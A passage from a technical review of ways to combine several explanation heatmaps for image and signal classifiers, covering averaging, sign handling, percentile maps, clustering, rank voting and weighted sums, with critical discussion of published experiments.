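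Image classifiers often have such alternatives. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels. A set is sufficient if the network still ranks the same class first when every other pixel is replaced with a masking colour, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Their tool, MULTEX, looks for several explanations of one image that share no pixels.

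MULTEX first splits the image into large random blocks, estimates how much each one contributes to the classification, and divides the important blocks further. It repeats this with different starting blocks and combines the results into a single heatmap. Then it places a circular window at a random position and masks everything outside. If the network no longer gives the original class, the window grows a few times and then moves, favouring areas that score highly on the heatmap. Once the window's contents are enough to give that class, MULTEX removes those pixels and adds them back, highest-scoring first, until the class returns. After several searches, it keeps the largest group of resulting explanations that overlap by no more than a chosen limit, which was zero in the experiments.

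MULTEX, applied to the network VGG19, found at least two disjoint explanations for about 96% of the 3,923 images in ImageNet-mini. An earlier method, Structured Attention Graphs, did so for 11%. One picture of a peacock had four explanations, but its combined heatmap had only two peaks. Another picture, which VGG19 classified as a tennis racket, had one explanation on the racket and another on the player's shorts. The shorts alone were enough to produce the label "tennis racket", which is clearly a mistake. On an averaged heatmap, a reader could mistake the shorts for harmless context that supports the racket.

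The 96% depends heavily on the definition of "sufficient". By default, a region is sufficient if it keeps the class in first place, however low its probability falls. Chockler and colleagues also ran MULTEX with the added requirement that the region keep at least 90% of the original confidence. The table shows the share of ImageNet-mini images with several disjoint explanations, calculated from the counts they report for three other networks.

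| Network | Same top class | Same top class and at least 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer) | 31% | 5% |

The drop was similar on two other image collections. For ResNet50, the share fell from 80% to 36% on Pascal VOC2012 and from 84% to 45% on ECSSD. The stricter requirement also helps explain why *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, which used the same 90% threshold, found several sufficient regions in only about 30% of images.

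Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to choose a class but many to be confident in it. For most images, therefore, any one of the regions it uses is enough to produce the label, but each additional region raises the confidence. A display that describes two regions as alternatives should make clear whether either one is enough for the label only or for the confidence as well.

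Within one sufficient region, patches can depend on each other to different degrees. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) tests this by removing patches from a region that keeps 90% of the original probability. The patches act like a logical "and" if the probability collapses, and the study calls their relationship compositional if it stays fairly high. Three equally bright patches in a heatmap could have either relationship.

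Some alternative explanations can be averaged without losing anything a viewer could use. Chockler and colleagues cut a picture of a dog into thin horizontal strips, then made one explanation from the odd strips and another from the even ones. The two share no dog pixels, but they look the same to a person.

### Scores of opposite sign

In an occlusion map, a negative score means covering the region raises the class score. Suppose a region scores +0.6 in one network and −0.6 in another. The average is zero, the same as for a region that neither network uses. Zero correctly describes how covering the region affects the mean output of the two networks, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether either network relies on the region.

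The result depends on what the software does with negative scores before averaging:

| Treatment of negative scores | +0.6 and −0.6 | 0 and 0 | +0.6 and +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Replace them with zero | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Take absolute values | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If one map scores a region +0.6 and another scores it −0.6, their signed average is 0, the same as for an unused region. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.6, the same as if both maps had scored it +0.6. Replacing negative scores with zero gives 0.3, which differs from both of those cases, but two maps that both score +0.3 would also average 0.3. It is safer to show separate averages of the positive and negative parts, so that the conflict appears as 0.3 and −0.3.

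No single treatment of negative scores suits every attribution method. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested all three treatments on 14 methods to see which best ranked the inputs a network needed above irrelevant ones. Absolute values worked best for Integrated Gradients, and replacing negative scores with zero worked best for KernelSHAP. Anyone averaging heatmaps from these two methods must either treat their scores differently or accept a worse version of one of them.

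### The amount of disagreement

An averaged heatmap doesn't show how much the individual maps disagree. If ten maps all give a region a score of 0.5, the average is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if five maps give the region 0 and the other five give it 1. The standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) measures this kind of spread in a network that recognises disturbances in recordings of electrical voltage. Its heatmaps score moments in a recording instead of pixels. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights that is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the training data. Chen and colleagues drew sets of weights from this distribution, computed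 an occlusion map for each, took absolute values and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1.

One of their recordings contained both a sag (a temporary drop in voltage) and flicker (a repeated fluctuation). Three sampled networks all correctly classified it as "Flicker+Sag", with similar levels of uncertainty. But the networks' maps differed in whether they attributed the decision to the sag, the flicker or both. An average of the three would highlight both disturbances without showing that the maps differed.

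Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sampled scores at each moment. Across 750 clean recordings, the mean gap was 0.83 on the scale from 0 to 1. When they added heavy noise to the recordings, the mean gap rose to 0.93 and the trained network's accuracy fell from 99% to 15%.

A gap of 0.83 is very large, but it partly reflects how Chen and colleagues sampled the networks. When they varied only the last layer's weights, the gap on clean recordings was 0.68. Varying all the weights also produced networks whose predictions differed much more than those of separately trained networks. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was 0.517 for the sampled networks and 0.004 for five networks trained from different random seeds. The spread of the sampled maps may therefore exaggerate how much the explanation would change if someone retrained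 the network.

The spread between maps, measured as the gap between percentiles, was also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Chen and colleagues used it to separate 104 stretches of real recordings from the synthetic ones, it reached an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, while the uncertainty of the prediction reached 0.94. Leaving the spread out of the display therefore matters little to an engineer who only wants to detect unfamiliar recordings, but it matters more to one who wants to know whether the sag or the flicker led to the label.

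### Which regions belong together

Displaying the standard deviation next to the average would show how much the maps disagree about each region, but not which regions occur in the same map. A classifier that Chockler and colleagues use in a proof illustrates this. It checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. With only four regions, all green, any two are sufficient, so there are six explanations: $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and so on. Each region appears in three of the six, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5 everywhere.

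A network that needs either both regions 1 and 2 or both regions 3 and 4 has only two explanations, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, but the average and the standard deviation are again 0.5 everywhere. Showing only regions 1 and 3 preserves the green classifier's prediction but not the other network's. Their explanations differ in how often regions occur together. For the network with fixed pairs, region 2 is in every explanation that contains region 1, but for the green classifier it is in only one out of three.

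One way to keep this information is to sort whole maps into groups and average within each group. Bykov and colleagues did this for the maps from their Bayesian neural network. They rescaled and shrank the sampled maps, then linked each map to its nearest neighbours. If $M$ is the matrix of links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map, they computed the eigenvalues of

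$$L=D-M$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which gives two groups. If the links form a chain from the first map to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, which gives one group. With real maps, a few stray links usually connect the groups, so Bykov and colleagues suggest counting the eigenvalues close to zero before a sudden jump.

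They applied the procedure to a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and found seven main groups of gradient maps. They interpret each group's average as one of the network's strategies, and the group's share of the samples as the strength of that strategy. An average over all the samples would have merged the seven patterns into one. A single illustrative image doesn't show how common such groups are, though.

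Chen and colleagues used *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to sort 500 sampled maps into five clusters. The maps were all for one recording of an oscillatory transient, a short high-frequency burst, and all the sampled networks had classified it correctly. In the tightest cluster, the highest scores were on the burst. Across the other clusters, the highest scores were progressively farther from it. Some networks therefore gave the right label while responding mainly to parts of the recording without the burst.

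A pointwise summary treats each moment separately, so it can't show that high scores at two moments come from different networks. This is true of the mean and of percentile maps, which show a low or high value from the sampled scores at each point. An engineer who saw only such a summary might conclude that one network compares the burst with its surroundings.

The number of clusters, five, deserves less weight than the shift itself, because *K*-means always returns as many clusters as requested, even if the data have no natural groups. A gradual shift looks more like the chain in the example above than like separate groups, so the five clusters may be sections of a continuous range.

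### What a single map can say about "and" and "or"

Averaging is not always to blame when a heatmap fails to separate "either region is enough" from "the network needs both". Many single maps can't separate them either. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a region is visible and 0 if it isn't. We can write the two rules as

$$f_{\text{and}}=x_1x_2,\qquad f_{\text{or}}=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

The "and" and "or" rules both equal 1 when both regions are visible. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$ for "and" and $1-\alpha$ for "or", and both integrate to ½ from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $(½,½)$ for both rules.

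Occlusion separates "and" from "or", but its scores for "or" are misleading. Covering either region takes the "and" output from 1 to 0, so each region scores 1. Covering only one region leaves the "or" output at 1, so each region scores 0, and a viewer would think that neither matters.

To describe the difference properly, we need a score for the pair:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two regions is +1 for "and" and −1 for "or". But a 7-by-7 grid has 49 regions and 1,176 pairs, far more than one heatmap can display.

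Schwenke and Atzmueller tested how well single maps represent logical rules in trained networks. They built 21 small datasets from "and", "or" and "exclusive or" (exactly one input is true), with some irrelevant inputs added. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on them, and focused on the networks that classified every test case correctly. Because they knew the rules, they could work out which inputs each answer required. A true "and" requires all of its inputs, while a true "or" requires only one true input.

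They then counted the cases in which at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. With both classes given equal weight, this happened in 26% of cases for Integrated Gradients, the best of the 14 methods, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP, 46% for Grad-CAM and 53% for the worst method. Most methods did worse when the network needed several inputs together than when one of several was enough, but Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern. All the methods did poorly on "exclusive or".

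Some of these errors may come from the networks rather than the maps. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that an irrelevant input can slightly change a network's numerical output without ever changing its answer, so a map that gives this input some credit could be accurate. The datasets are also much simpler than photographs. Still, the results show that perfect classification doesn't guarantee a map that ranks the needed inputs correctly, even when the rule is very simple.

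Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged attribution scores over many cases and used the results as weights in a simple classifier. With all 14 attribution methods, the classifier was more accurate using weights for pairs of inputs than weights for single inputs. With Grad-CAM, for example, accuracy was 75% against 67%. Most of the methods produce only one score per input, so the extra information came from which inputs had high scores together across many cases, and averaging the maps input by input would have removed it.

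A set of separate maps can also express what a single map cannot. If each map marks a minimal sufficient region, the parts within a map are joined by "and", and the maps are joined by "or". For example, the maps $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ together mean "regions 1 and 2, or regions 3 and 4".

### When the spread is only noise

One argument for averaging is that maps often differ only because of estimation error. This argument works well for reruns of SmoothGrad or KernelSHAP, where a viewer loses nothing important by seeing only the average.

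To find out whether a spread is estimation error, we can compute each map with more random samples. Suppose that every map is an average of $m$ independent samples. At a given pixel, the variance between maps is

$$V(m)=\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{m}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of a single sample, and $\tau^2$ is the variance that would remain between the maps with unlimited samples. If the maps have a variance of 0.05 with 100 samples each and 0.02 with 400 samples each, then $s^2=4$ and $\tau^2=0.01$. Estimation error accounts for four-fifths of the original variance. If it were the only source, quadrupling the samples would have reduced the variance to 0.0125. The remaining 0.01 has another source, such as differences between networks or settings.

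A stable average is not evidence that the individual maps agree. In a test on 150 recordings, Chen and colleagues increased the number of sampled networks from 5 to 100. The share of the mean map's total score that fell within the disturbance changed only from 0.615 to 0.614. By this measure the mean was already stable with five networks, although the individual maps could differ greatly.

In both Chen and colleagues' study and Bykov and colleagues' study, the spread in the heatmaps comes from changing the network. For a fixed set of weights, the occlusion maps in the first study and the gradient maps in the second involve no random sampling.

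If estimation error doesn't explain the spread, the next step is to test the highlighted regions on the network in use. In the four-region example, we could mask the image so that only region 1 is visible, then only region 2, and then both.

| What is true of the network | Only region 1 visible | Only region 2 visible | Both visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | keeps the class | keeps the class | keeps the class |
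| It needs both regions | loses the class | loses the class | keeps the class |
| It needs only region 1, and region 2's score was an error | keeps the class | loses the class | keeps the class |

MULTEX already checks each of its explanations in this way, so they can't be artefacts of a noisy ranking. They could still be artefacts of masking, because a small patch on a plain background is unlike the images the network learned from. Repeating the test with a blurred background would help rule this out. Recording the confidence as well as the class would also be useful, since ConvNeXt's results changed so much when Chockler and colleagues required 90% of the original confidence.

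## Combining heatmaps by maximum, agreement or rank

Averaging is one of many rules for turning a region's scores in several heatmaps into one score. We could also take the highest, lowest or median score, or ignore the scores and use only each map's ranking of the regions. None of these rules needs training data or quality scores, and they measure different properties of the maps.

Suppose that we have five maps of an image with four regions, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

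| Region | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Region A comes top in four maps, B has a middling score in all five, C scores highly in only one, and D in none. The rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Question it answers |
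|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.06 | How high is the score on average? |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Is the score high in any map? |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Is the score high in every map? |
| Product | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | Is the score high in every map, and how high in each? |
| 25th percentile | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | What score do at least three-quarters of the maps reach? |
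| Median | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | What score do at least half of the maps reach? |
| Borda count | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | How often does the region rank above another one? |

Region C would look most important under the maximum, B under the minimum or the product, and A under the other rules.

### Maximum, minimum and product

If every score is 0 or 1, the maximum is the union of the marked regions and the minimum is their intersection. The maximum suits someone who must not miss anything, because it keeps C's highest score, while the mean lowers it to 0.30. However, one faulty map is enough to make a region look important.

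Taking the maximum inflates noise more as the number of maps grows. If the scores are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the maximum of 10 maps is about 1.5 on average, and the maximum of 100 maps is about 2.5, while the mean approaches 0. The maximum is therefore a bad choice for combining reruns of a method that differ only in their random samples.

The minimum has the opposite weakness. Region A gets 0 because of map 5, although the other four maps score it at 0.7 or more. The product also gives A 0, but it depends on every map's score, while the minimum depends only on the lowest. The product shrinks as the number of maps grows, which is why B gets only 0.045. Taking the fifth root raises this to 0.54. The product makes no sense for maps with negative scores, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

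The maximum and minimum need maps on a common scale. If one method's positive scores are ten times larger than the others', the maximum is little more than a copy of that method's map. The product does not need a common scale, because rescaling one map multiplies every region's product by the same factor. A common remedy for the maximum and minimum is to subtract each method's mean score and divide by the standard deviation. But Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) point out in *NormEnsembleXAI* that subtracting the mean can change a score's sign, and that the maximum can leave only positive values and the minimum only negative ones. With twelve maps, the maximum is negative only where all twelve scores are, which would happen at one pixel in 4,096 if each score were independently negative half the time.

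Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues merged maps from twelve attribution methods for the network ResNet-18, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for maps standardised by mean and standard deviation. Pixel flipping is a deletion test. The class test measures how similar a map is to the map for another class chosen at random.

| Rule | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Class test (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
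|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.790 |
| Maximum | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.670 |
| Minimum | 0.058 | 0.631 | 0.638 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.024 | 0.682 | 0.700 |

The maximum did as well as the mean on pixel flipping, but its maps for different classes were much more alike. This may be because some of the twelve methods highlight strong edges regardless of the class, and the maximum keeps everything that any method highlights.

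The choice of normalisation also affected which rule did best. When Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues standardised the maps by median and interquartile range instead, the maximum beat the mean in the pointing game, by 0.750 to 0.700. In every category of test, a different single method outperformed all the merged maps.

### A signed maximum for lesions of different sizes

Multiple sclerosis causes brain lesions that are visible on MRI scans. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline these lesions, using scans from 687 patients. They wanted one heatmap per lesion. The network has a separate output for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), so a lesion of 100 voxels has 100 gradient maps, each showing how the scan affects one output voxel.

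Spagnolo and colleagues first averaged these maps, but averaging gives large lesions systematically lower values, which makes the maps of different lesions hard to compare. An output voxel depends mainly on the part of the scan close to it, so at any given point in a large lesion, most of the maps are near zero and pull the average down. If each output depended only on the input voxel in the same position, with a gradient of 1, the average would be 0.1 throughout a lesion of 10 voxels and 0.001 throughout a lesion of 1,000, even though the network processes every voxel in the same way. The effect is weaker in real networks because their outputs also respond to neighbouring voxels.

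They replaced the average with a signed maximum, which takes the gradient with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign:

$$S(v)=g_{u^*}(v),\qquad u^*=\arg\max_{u\in\Omega}|g_u(v)|$$

Here $\Omega$ is the lesion, and $g_u(v)$ is the gradient of output voxel $u$ with respect to input voxel $v$. Each value on the map is the strongest effect that an input voxel has on any part of the lesion. If the gradients at one point are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.9, the signed maximum is −0.9, while the ordinary maximum is 0.5. In the simplified example, every voxel gets a value of 1 in both the small and the large lesion.

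Spagnolo and colleagues computed the signed maximum for each of 50 noisy copies of a scan, but still averaged the 50 results, as in SmoothGrad. This seems sensible, since the aim is to smooth away the noise without smoothing away the differences between output voxels.

On FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which these lesions look bright, the gradients were positive inside the lesion and negative around it, so brighter tissue inside or darker tissue outside would raise the lesion's score. An ordinary maximum could have hidden much of the negative ring.

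The evidence that the new maps are comparable is limited. Spagnolo and colleagues show one large and one small lesion whose values are similar under the signed maximum. They also report the median peak value on FLAIR scans for four groups: 2.00 for correctly detected lesions, 1.63 for false detections, 1.20 for missed lesions, and 0.47 for random volumes without a lesion. They suggest that peak values could help flag the network's errors. But they give no such figures for the averaged maps, and we cannot tell from a difference in medians how reliably a peak value identifies an individual false detection.

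The signed maximum has its own size bias, because adding voxels to a lesion can raise the largest absolute gradient but never lower it. If false detections tend to be smaller than real lesions, part of the difference in peak values could be due to size.

### Percentile maps

A percentile map is a less extreme version of the maximum or minimum. For the 5th percentile of 100 maps, we sort the scores at each pixel and take the fifth-lowest, so up to four maps can score a region at zero without erasing it from the combined map. With only five maps, the 5th percentile is the minimum.

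Bykov and colleagues use the 5th percentile as an "intersection" and the 95th as a "union". They tested both on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, with maps from 100 separately trained networks. They measured the AUC for separating digit pixels from the background and the share of positive scores that fell on the digit.

| Map | AUC | Share of positive scores on the digit |
|---|---|---|
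| 5th percentile | 0.156 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.497 | 0.936 |
| 95th percentile | 0.877 | 0.774 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers the object but extends past its edges, while the intersection covers little of the object but almost never includes anything outside it.

The 5th-percentile map's AUC of 0.156 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so digit pixels generally rank below the background in that map. This would happen if scores on the digit ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across networks while the background stayed near zero. The digit's 5th percentile would then be very low and its 95th very high, and the average would be uninformative, as it was here. The union's high AUC may therefore partly reflect where the maps vary most, rather than where the scores are reliably positive.

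On the tissue images from the same study, the AUC for cancer cells rose steadily from 0.596 at the 1st percentile to 0.682 at the median and 0.720 at the 99th. Bykov and colleagues recommend high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the main risk, and low percentiles for finding the tissue most likely to be cancerous.

Low percentiles are also useful for checking whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. One network had learned to recognise horses partly from a watermark that often appeared in horse photographs. The watermark scored highly even in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. A high score in the 95th-percentile map would have been much weaker evidence, since a few samples can produce one.

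The best percentile depends on the task. In a test on ImageNet, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found that the 5th-percentile map beat the standard map on pixel flipping. Chen and colleagues used computer-generated voltage signals and measured the share of the total score that lay within the disturbance. The 5th percentile raised this share from 0.437 to 0.627 for swells (temporary rises in voltage) but lowered it from 0.125 to 0.078 for interruptions. Averaged over all types of disturbance, the share rose from 0.641 to 0.656, but the overlap between the disturbance and an equally long set of top-scoring moments fell from 0.677 to 0.643.

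Low percentiles can also leave nothing to display when every moment scores zero in at least a few of the maps. With one way of sampling networks, Chen and colleagues had no valid 5th-percentile map for 99 of the 3,000 generated signals.

A simpler form of agreement uses only the sign of each score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), a study of ocean dynamics, treats a point's relevance as more certain if its score has the same sign in every sampled network. This is stronger evidence when there are more networks, because five random signs all agree one time in 16, while 100 almost never do.

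### The median

The median ignores extreme scores at both ends. In the example, map 5 lowers the mean for A to 0.66 but leaves the median at 0.8. Ignoring map 5 helps if it is faulty but loses information if it reflects a real alternative.

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) develops a statistical test for a pixel's median score. The method adds noise to an image several times, computes a map for each copy, and counts how many maps score the pixel above a threshold. If the true median were exactly at the threshold, each map would have an even chance of scoring the pixel above it. With ten maps, the probability of nine or more doing so would be 11/1,024, or about 1%, and the probability of eight or more would be 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a pixel therefore counts as important if at least nine of the ten maps score it above the threshold, unimportant if at least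 nine score it below, and undecided otherwise. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, the resulting three-colour display can show that a pixel is undecided.

Gan and colleagues also produce a continuous map by averaging only the middle scores at each pixel, seven out of ten by default. They compared it with SmoothGrad's plain mean on ResNet50, measuring how much each map varied between noisy versions of an image. Dropping the extremes reduced the standard deviation modestly, by 5% with 10 samples and 11% with 70.

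The effect on fidelity was mixed. Gan and colleagues measured fidelity on 1,000 images as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Their map scored lower than a single map for the attribution methods ScoreCAM (0.433 against 0.466) and RISE (0.374 against 0.401), but higher for IGOS (0.277 against 0.236). When they added noise to the test images, their map did better for all three. However, they compared it with a single map rather than the plain mean, so the improvement may come from combining several maps and not from the median.

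Unlike the mean, the median, maximum and minimum can also change the total that the maps share. The maps $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ each have a total of 1, and so does their mean. Their median and minimum are zero everywhere, and their maximum is 1 everywhere, with a total of 3. If the maps came from Integrated Gradients with the same baseline, only the mean would still add up to the change in the model's output. The mean is also the only one of these rules that gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model or an ensemble.

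### Voting on ranks

Rank voting treats each heatmap as a ballot that lists the regions from most to least important. It needs no normalisation, because rescaling a map's scores does not change their order. However, it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it treats scores of 0.90 and 0.89 the same as scores of 0.90 and 0.01.

In a *Borda count*, a region gets one point for each region ranked below it, and we add up its points over all the maps. With four regions, first place is worth 3 points and last place 0. Region A gets 3 points from each of the first four maps and none from the fifth, for a total of 12. Region B comes second in every map and gets $5\times2=10$.

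*Reciprocal rank fusion* gives a region with rank $r_j$ in map $j$ the score

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{k+r_j}$$

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, invented the rule to merge lists of search results. They set $k=60$, which keeps a single first place from dominating the total. In the example, A scores $4/61+1/64\approx0.0812$, B 0.0806, C 0.0796 and D 0.0786. The order is the same as in the Borda count because $1/(60+r)$ is almost a straight line over four ranks.

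The Borda count and reciprocal rank fusion can differ when there are many regions. Suppose two maps each rank 256 patches. Patch P comes 1st in one map and 101st in the other, and patch Q comes 41st in both. The Borda count puts Q ahead, with 430 points to 410. Reciprocal rank fusion puts P ahead, with 0.0226 to 0.0198, because it gives more weight to places near the top. In a Borda count, the difference between 200th and 220th place matters as much as the difference between 1st and 21st. Reciprocal rank fusion may therefore suit heatmaps better, since most patches in a typical map have scores near zero and their order is largely noise.

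Cormack and colleagues found that the exact value of $k$ was not critical for search results. Retrieval quality, measured by mean average precision, was 0.207 with $k=0$, between 0.214 and 0.215 for values from 50 to 90, and 0.210 with $k=500$. The merged list was also usually better than the best individual search system's list. They could check these results against people's judgements of which documents were relevant, but no equivalent reference exists for heatmaps.

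The *Kemeny–Young* method finds the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the maps. If a map ranks C above B and the proposed order has B above C, that counts as one disagreement. The order A, B, C, D has five disagreements with the example maps, and no other order has fewer. Four regions have 24 possible orders and 20 regions have about $2.4\times10^{18}$, so an exact search quickly becomes impractical.

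The *Schulze method* compares regions in pairs and can rank them even when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine maps rank A above B by 7 to 2, B above C by 6 to 3, and C above A by 5 to 4. The strength of a chain of victories is the number of maps supporting its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. Comparing every pair this way gives the order A, B, C.

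All these votes count every map equally. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* weights the rankings by several quality measures instead.

### Testing rank voting on images

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN conference, April 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues compared the four voting rules with simple averaging. They tested ten attribution methods on two network architectures (ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121), using ImageNet and three medical image datasets. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, averaged each map's scores within each patch, and ranked the patches. Then they masked the top 20 patches, about 8% of a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, and measured the effect on the network.

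The theory behind such votes assumes that every map is a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, and that a ranking $\pi$ becomes exponentially less likely with its distance $d$ from it:

$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

A larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Xu and colleagues cannot observe $\pi^*$, so they use the result of the vote instead. They combine the top $n$ explanations and measure each one's distance from the combined ranking. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether these distances follow the assumed distribution. They use the smallest $n$ that passes, and compare this filtered vote with a naive vote over all ten methods.

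The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. Lower is better in every column.

| Rule | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single map | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, naive | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
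| Reciprocal rank fusion, naive | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, naive | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, naive | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The paper's definitions do not quite match these numbers. It defines fidelity as the drop in classification performance after masking, and consistency as the percentage of predictions that change. A good map should score high on both, yet the paper marks low values as better. The figures make more sense if fidelity is the performance that remains after masking and consistency is the percentage of predictions that stay the same.

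On ImageNet, all four filtered votes beat the best single map on fidelity, and none of the naive votes did. But the best single map was more consistent, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 for filtered Borda (lower is better). On DermaMNIST, the filtered votes beat the best single map on both measures, though salt-and-pepper noise in the images worsened their fidelity more, by 0.066 to 0.099 compared with 0.033 for the best single map.

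Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to meeting the theory's assumptions. A simpler explanation is that the filter removes weak methods. Filtered Borda improved ImageNet fidelity by 0.06 over the simple average, with 0.02 coming from the switch to a naive Borda count and 0.04 from filtering. For Schulze, switching from averaging to voting made the result worse, and the whole gain came from the filter. The table doesn't include a simple average of the filtered maps, so we can't tell whether voting was necessary. Rieger and Hansen's plain average also matched human markings better when it included only their two strongest methods.

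Xu and colleagues do not specify how they chose the "top" explanations. If they used the same masking test and images as in the evaluation, the filtered votes had an unfair advantage over the naive ones. A fair comparison would require selecting the methods on separate images, then applying both voting and averaging to that selection.

The noise model also assumes that a single correct ranking exists, but Sarpong and Commey stress that attribution methods often compute different quantities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the maps come from a common true ranking. Maps that pass their test cluster around a shared order in the expected way, but several variants of one flawed method could cluster just as well.

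The theory also requires the rankings to be independent. Xu and colleagues checked this by training separate networks on non-overlapping parts of the data, and found no meaningful difference from networks trained on the same data. Splitting the data makes the networks more independent, but not the attribution methods. Five of the ten methods (gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants) estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output, and two others, occlusion and feature ablation, measure the effect of removing parts of the image. An unweighted vote over all ten gives half the votes to the contribution methods because the software library offers more of them.

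## Weighting or selecting heatmaps by a quality score

Averages and unweighted votes count every heatmap equally, even if some maps are clearly worse than others. A weighted sum can give the better maps more influence. For $J$ normalised maps $E_1,\dots,E_J$, it is

$$E^w=\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_jE_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j=1$$

In a weighted sum, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 turn the maps $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ into $(0.59, 0.41)$. Equal weights give the plain average. A weight of 1 for one map and 0 for the others selects that map as the primary one, so a search over all possible weights can end in an average, a selection or anything in between. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, merges explanations with a weighted sum and lets the user set the weights or optimise them.

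Unequal weights need a reason, and there is none when the maps come from networks that differ only in their random seed, because nobody can know in advance which map should get more weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) treats such networks as exchangeable and weights them equally. Any fixed weights that add to one would give the right map on average, but the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.50 for two equal weights and 0.58 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the unequal weights only add noise. Unequal weights can be justified for maps from different attribution methods, because we can test which of them perform better.

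### Lowering sensitivity and complexity

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) made an early proposal in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They wanted explanations to have low sensitivity (similar inputs with the same prediction get similar explanations), high faithfulness (the scores of a set of features correlate with the change in output when those features are replaced) and low complexity (a few features get most of the credit). They developed ways of merging explanations aimed at lowering sensitivity and complexity, but considered faithfulness harder to handle.

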